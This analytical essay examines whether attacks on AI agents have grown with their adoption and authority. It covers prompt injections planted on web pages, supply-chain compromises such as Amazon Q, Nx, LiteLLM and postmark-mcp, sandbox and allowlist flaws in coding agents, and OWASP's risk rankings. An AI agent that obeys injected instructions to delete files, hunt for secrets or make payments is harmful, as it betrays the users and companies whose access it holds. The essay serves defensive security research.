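Larger claims about exposure are disputed. In April 2026, Ox said that a design choice in MCP could let attackers run commands on as many as 200,000 servers. Anthropic called the behaviour expected. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that attackers could gain access to databases, chat histories and keys. But a server is at risk only if an outsider can influence the command that starts an MCP program on it, so the number of installations is a poor measure of how many servers attackers could enter.

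Some attackers want computing power and have no interest in the agents themselves. Before it turned to packages, TeamPCP was known for attacking exposed cloud systems and using hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency. Its targets included Ray, software that spreads AI work across many machines. Oligo Security also links it to ShadowRay 2.0, a 2025 campaign against Ray, although McCarthy considers the shared infrastructure weak evidence that the same people were responsible. AI servers have plenty of spare computing power, which was one of the things Dodson and colleagues found missing from industrial controllers.

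### Why suppliers offer both breadth and authority

An attacker who compromises a supplier can reach the many customers who install its code and act with whatever permissions those customers have given the product.

Suppose the vendor of the office assistant serves 500 companies and installs a poisoned version of the library that reads their mail. The malware runs inside the vendor's software, where it can copy the tokens for every company's mailbox and payment account. The theft doesn't go through the model, so the thief doesn't need a convincing invoice and the model can't refuse. If companies have to confirm payments on the assistant's own screen, the thief can bypass it by contacting the payment service directly, but a limit that the payment service enforces would still hold.

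| Case | Known scale | What the agent contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Nearly a million installations; no known losses | Was meant to carry out the deletion |
| Nx | More than 2,000 leaked secrets | Helped to search for secrets |
| Salesloft Drift | More than 700 organisations potentially affected | Its stored tokens |
| postmark-mcp | About 1,500 downloads a week | Passed its mail through the package |
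| LiteLLM | More than 119,000 downloads | Nothing, though agent software spread the package |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | More than 170 packages | Its settings files helped the malware to persist |

Attackers who compromise a popular package risk being discovered, because its many users may notice something wrong. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM and removed the malicious versions within hours. It now recommends a "cooldown", a setting that stops a computer from installing any version less than, say, three days old. That would have protected people from the malicious LiteLLM and Nx releases. It would do little against a malicious package that nobody reports for months, and it can delay urgent security fixes unless the computer's owner makes an exception for them.

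These cases are weaker evidence about why attackers chose their targets. Nx and the Red Hat packages would have been valuable to thieves even if AI agents had never existed. TeamPCP seems to have reached LiteLLM because LiteLLM happened to run a compromised scanner, and none of the first-hand accounts shows that the group was looking for agents. Amazon Q and postmark-mcp are clearer examples, because in both cases the attacker designed the attack around what an agent was allowed to do.

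## Whether attacks have grown with agents' reach

If attackers' incentives rise with agents' reach, four things should happen as companies adopt agents and give them more permissions.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks rise with use | Attempts increase as agents run more sessions | Attempts stay level while use grows |
| Widely used platforms draw more than their share | More attempts per session than on smaller platforms with similar defences | The same number per session, or fewer |
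| Agents with more authority draw costlier attacks | Attackers spend more time and money on agents that control more | The same cheap tricks everywhere |
| Attackers move from pranks to profit | A growing share of attempts seek something of value | Pranks keep their share |

A rise in attacks alongside use is the weakest of these tests, because it would happen even if attackers chose their targets at random. Comparing platforms is more demanding. Suppose that

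attempts = *k* × sessions<sup>*b*</sup>

where *k* is a constant. If *b* is 1, sessions on popular and obscure platforms face the same number of attempts. If *b* is above 1, popular platforms draw more than their share. For example, a platform with ten times as many sessions and 20 times as many attempts as its rival gives a *b* of about 1.3. Expected return suggests that *b* should exceed 1 over at least some range, because thieves have no reason to attack a platform until it is large enough to repay their costs.

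### How quickly agents have spread

In an annual survey on AI by the consultancy McKinsey, 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent the year before (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22 per cent. At the large organisations, 31 per cent were scaling coding agents.

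The earlier survey ran from 25 June to 29 July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*. The later one ran in May and early June 2026. Both surveys count organisations, not agents, so a company that ran ten agents in 2025 and a thousand in 2026 could give the same answer both times. The answers also don't show what the agents were allowed to do.

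Public software projects offer a more detailed record, because coding agents often leave configuration files or signatures behind. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19 per cent of GitHub projects showed such traces in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) put the share at 22.2 to 28.7 per cent of 128,018 projects. In early April 2026, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found 26.5 to 32.9 per cent in a nearly identical set.

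They also examined 12,794 projects started since the end of August 2025 and found traces in at least 71.8 per cent. Many of these projects were about AI agents, so they may not be typical. A project with one agent-written change also counts the same as a project that agents write almost entirely.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) measured intensity of use by counting commits, which are saved changes to a project's code. In projects with at least one commit attributed to AI, the share of commits attributed to AI rose from 1.6 per cent in December 2025 to 6.7 per cent in March 2026, excluding ordinary bots. The number of agent commits may have grown much less than the share, because the same census recorded about 320,000 a month both in mid-2025 and at the peak of the later period, though its record of recent commits is incomplete.

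### Dividing attacks by adoption

Google scanned public web pages and found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The table divides this increase by the growth in adoption to give a rough indication of whether each agent faced more attacks. Each adoption series is first converted to three months of steady growth.

| Measure of adoption | Change | Growth per three months | Implied change in attacks "per agent" |
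|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller firms scaling agents | 22% to 22% | None | Up 32% |
| Large firms scaling agents | 27% to 40% in about ten months | 12% | Up 18% |
| GitHub projects with agent traces | 15% to 26.5% in under six months | 35% | Almost none |
| AI share of commits in adopting projects | 1.6% to 6.7% in three months | 319% | Down 68% |

Attacks per agent rose by a third, stayed level or fell by two-thirds, depending on the row. None of these results is meaningful. The McKinsey surveys cover different months from the scan and include agents that never open a web page. Coding agents do browse, but a count of their commits doesn't show how often. For the attack figure, Google counted pages rather than the agents that read them, and it doesn't say whether it corrected for differences in the size of the archive's snapshots.

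Better data wouldn't rescue the calculation, because a planted page is a scalable attack. An agent that reads a typical selection of web pages meets injections at this rate:

injections met per session = pages read per session × share of pages with injections

The number of injections an agent encounters per session doesn't depend on how many agents there are. If the number of agents doubled while the share of malicious pages rose by 32 per cent, each agent would encounter 32 per cent more injections per session, and all agents together would encounter 2.64 times as many. Dividing 1.32 by 2 would wrongly suggest that the danger to each agent had fallen by about a third.

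Google repeated the same search, so the rise it found can't simply come from more people looking for injections in 2026, as it could in most evidence on attacks. This modestly supports the prediction that attacks rise with use, although the comparison covers only three months and gives no absolute numbers.

McKinsey's figures allow a stronger test. If attacks grow with agents' reach, attacks on large firms' agents should have grown faster, because large firms expanded their use of agents and smaller firms didn't. Cheaper attack tools would have affected both groups, so this comparison makes them easier to rule out as the cause. But the test needs records from the firms themselves, since researchers can't tell from a planted page whose agents have read it.

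### Coding agents

Coding agents are the strongest case for the claim that attacks have grown with agents' reach. Developers use them widely, and they can run commands on machines that often hold passwords and publishing tokens. Attackers have written instructions for these agents in the Amazon Q and Nx attacks and in the planted AGENTS.md file.

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* includes a survey of 53 agent projects. The data came from GitHub in April 2026, according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*. Coding agents made up 28 of the 53 projects, including the five that were growing fastest. Help Net Security lists the projects with the most security advisories, which are notices about flaws:

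| Project | Type | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 22 |
| AutoGPT | General agent platform | 15 |
| Dify | General agent platform | 13 |
| Roo-Code | Coding agent | 11 |

The two coding agents account for 33 of the 118 advisories, or 28 per cent, although coding agents make up 53 per cent of the projects in the survey. These counts don't support Help Net Security's description of coding agents as "the epicenter". Including the projects outside the top five could change this result. Cyber Security News reports that Cline, another coding agent, had 11 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

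More importantly, advisories count flaws and not attacks. Anthropic may have fixed all 22 of Claude Code's before any criminal used them. A product with no advisories could be very secure, or its owner may never have looked for flaws. There are also several reasons why popular coding agents would accumulate advisories even if attackers ignored them:

- **More researchers are looking.** *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found 39 relevant papers from less than two years, most of them from the latest year. Researchers may choose popular products for much the same reason that attackers would, so advisories could track popularity without any attacker being involved.
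- **The projects report openly.** OWASP drew its data from public repositories, where outsiders can see the notices. A company that runs a closed agent on its own servers can fix a flaw quietly.
- **They change fast.** Seven projects released updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. New code brings new flaws.
- **They run code by design.** One flaw in the code editor Cursor let an attacker tamper with the agent's environment so that commands on its approved list, such as "git branch", ran the attacker's code. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent's own output could move the boundary of the sandbox meant to confine it. In a program that only displays text, neither mistake would have been possible.

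Known attacks on coding agents are better evidence than advisories, but their number has to be compared with how much people use these agents. Help Net Security cites an analysis by the investment firm a16z that found coding to be the largest business use of AI by nearly a factor of ten. If the same is true of agents, coding agents should receive nearly ten times as many attacks as the next most used kind, even if attackers have no preference for them. A long list of attacks on coding agents is therefore consistent with *b* = 1.

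Comparing individual products is even harder. Khosravani and Mockus compare their own count of commits with another team's count of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project.

| Product | Pull requests | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Which coding agent appears to be attacked more often can depend on whether its activity is counted in pull requests or commits. Codex usually works in the cloud and submits pull requests, and merging these tends to erase its signature from the commit record. Claude Code tends to commit directly and sign its work. If each product had suffered ten attacks, Claude Code's attack rate would appear 159 times as high as Codex's per pull request, while Codex's would appear about 1,000 times as high as Claude Code's per commit. Even one product's activity is easy to undercount, since searching only for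 Claude Code's bot account finds just 3.3 per cent of the commits found by combining several methods.

### OWASP's ranking and the incidents behind it

In August 2026, OWASP published a new Top 10 for applications built on language models, separate from its list for agents. The entry most closely related to authority, "excessive agency", rose from sixth place to third. The term means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

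For the first time, the project also checked its experts' votes against records of actual problems. According to the software security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the records for one-quarter. The project's leaders wanted the records to be able to change an entry's rank when they differed widely from the vote, but didn't want one year of noisy data to override practitioners' judgement.

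The records probably had little to do with the rise of excessive agency in the ranking. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity writes in the announcement from OWASP (2026) that the experts' vote and the records matched most clearly on this risk. If so, the vote alone would have put it in roughly the same place.

Prompt injection stayed first because the vote outweighed the records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. A weighted average of positions would not have kept it first, since first place in the vote and eleventh in the records would average 3.5, while an entry in second place on both would average 2. OWASP presumably combined scores instead of positions, and prompt injection must have had a large lead in the vote.

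The change from sixth to third also can't show that incidents became more common, because the 2025 list used no incident data. Jeremy London of Keeper Security attributes the rise to how companies now use AI. When the list began, most applications were chat programs or did a single step, and by 2026 agents with memory and access to files had become normal. This is good evidence that experts think greater authority makes failures more harmful, but it is little help in judging whether attackers try harder.

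Not every record is an attack, either. Some may describe flaws that nobody has exploited, or accidents like the one with Replit's coding agent. Misinformation, such as a confident wrong answer, can do a lot of damage without any attacker. It ranked near the top of the records and near the bottom of the vote, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

OWASP argues that few clean cases of prompt injection reach a public database because teams work hard to stop these attacks, and that the count therefore understates the risk. This may be true, but the count would also be low if few people were attacking, or if attacks were succeeding unnoticed. The argument also needs independent support, such as records of blocked attempts, because it treats a low count as a sign of danger, and a high count would have seemed to be one too.

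Classification may explain part of the gap. If an email makes an agent leak a file, a database could list the incident as a disclosure of sensitive information without mentioning the prompt injection that caused it. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten risks on its list for agents.

### If the incentive is growing, where are the losses?

The strongest evidence against the claim is that attackers seem to have achieved little. Most injections on the public web are crude, and nobody has confirmed that a real agent paid any of the websites that demanded money. If agents had become valuable targets, one might expect more victims by now.

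Attacks may go unreported because victims don't notice them or keep quiet. Help Net Security cites IBM data showing that only 37 per cent of organisations have a policy for detecting AI tools that employees use without approval. A company that doesn't know it has an agent is unlikely to discover that someone has hijacked the agent.

But the more thefts there are, the less likely it is that all of them go unreported. Suppose one victim in 100 notices a theft and reports it publicly. The chance that nobody reports anything is then 37 per cent with 100 victims and about 5 per cent with 300. Unreported theft on this scale could easily explain why researchers haven't confirmed a payment. For 100,000 thefts to go unreported, the chance of a victim reporting one would have to be closer to one in 100,000. That is conceivable for a $3 charge that looks like a software licence, but hardly for a $5,000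 payment.

The evidence that attackers have moved from pranks to profit is only suggestive. Google's scan found mostly pranks and experiments, and a few months later Zscaler reported a campaign selling fake licences to agents. But researchers don't necessarily publish attacks in the order they happened. Unit 42 found the scam advertisement in December 2025, during the period Google's scan covered, and criminals had stolen passwords through coding agents' software earlier that year. Researchers also have more reason to publish a theft than another prank. And Google's malicious category combines theft with the destruction of files, so vandals could account for the whole 32 per cent.

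There is even less evidence that giving agents more authority draws attacks that take more effort. Forcepoint, quoted by Help Net Security, points out that the impact of an injection grows with the agent's privileges, but this describes the harm done, not the attackers' effort. Writing a hidden request for $5,000 takes no more work than writing one for $3. The attack that reached LiteLLM took weeks and considerable skill, but it would have been worthwhile to the attackers even without any agents. Criminals mostly ignored industrial controllers for years despite the controllers' power over physical equipment, so attackers may not be quick to target powerful agents either.

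### Data that would settle it

Vendors could test most of these predictions with records they probably already hold. The most useful figure would be the monthly number of attempted injections per 1,000 sessions for each kind of agent. Vendors would need to run the same detector on every month's sessions, because an improved detector could make attacks appear to increase when they hadn't.

Counts of attacks should also separate campaigns from attempts. A thief who sends the same email to a million assistants makes a million attempts with very little effort, while a spy who writes 50 emails to one minister's assistant works much harder to make only 50. The number of attempts measures the danger to users, but the number of campaigns and the effort each appears to take are better signs of attackers' incentives. If vendors also recorded each campaign's purpose, they could see whether attackers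 were moving from pranks to profit.

Data on losses has to come from a source other than vendors, because a vendor may not know that a payment was fraudulent. Banks and card companies could mark disputed payments that an agent had made. Reporting laws will help with some large cases. For example, the EU's rules for financial firms require notice of a major incident within four hours, but firms won't file a notice for a loss as small as a $3 licence.

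To find out whether popular platforms draw more than their share of attacks, researchers would need to compare platforms with similar defences and permissions but different numbers of users. They could measure the defences by running the same adaptive attacks against each platform. Without that measurement, they couldn't tell whether a platform drew few attacks because it was unattractive to attackers or because it was well protected.

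Authority is easier to isolate. Researchers could run identical decoy purchasing agents, half publicly advertising a spending limit of $50 and half a limit of $5,000. The limits would have to be public. If a vendor instead gave a payment tool to a random half of its customers, attackers who couldn't tell which customers had it would attack both halves equally, even if the tool had made the whole product more tempting. If 100 campaigns targeted the $50 decoys and 130 the $5,000 decoys, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20. A bigger gap, or more elaborate attacks on the $5,000 decoys, would be direct evidence that authority attracts attackers. Like the industrial honeypots, though, the decoys would miss an attacker who had already chosen a real target.
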